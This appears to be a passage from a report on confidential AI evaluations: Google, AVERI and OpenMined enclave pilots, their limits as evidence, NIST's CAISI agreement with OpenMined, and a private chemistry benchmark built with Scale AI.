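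Such connections are normal in a small field, where the people who understand a new technology best have often worked on it. Despite these connections, if Google, AVERI and OpenMined all say a test took place on a certain machine, it almost certainly did. Their accounts are good evidence that the software can work and that Google's lawyers will accept this kind of test for at least one model. The admissions of weaknesses in Google's system are especially credible, because Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

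The accounts are much weaker evidence that the secrets were safe. Nobody reports having hired a team to steal the prompts, and a successful theft might have left no trace. A better test would be to put some worthless prompts in the enclave, give a few security researchers the powers of a dishonest Google engineer, and offer them a reward for reading the prompts. An outside group should publish the result whether or not the researchers succeed.

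Successful pilots are also more likely to become public. A company that gives up after months of legal talks has little reason to write about it, so nobody can estimate how often these arrangements fail. The published cases all involve organisations that wanted to cooperate.

### The American collaboration

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, is part of NIST. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. As a government institute, CAISI could help to correct the bias toward reporting successes if it publishes its failures too.

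The agreement covers dangerous capabilities, but NIST also wants to measure the effects of AI in real use, such as whether it makes workers more productive. The data for this often belongs to employers who don't want to share it. NIST says the research will inform voluntary standards and advice on good practice. If these included a standard contract and an agreed list of things to check in an attestation, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate both from scratch each time.

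The announcement contains no results or timetable. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first benchmark from the centre's partnership with Scale AI. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions, which the developers kept private so that models couldn't have seen them before. Scale has evaluated about 30 models on it. The partnership began in February 2025 and took more than a year and a half to produce this benchmark, so results from the agreement with OpenMined may not appear until late 2027.
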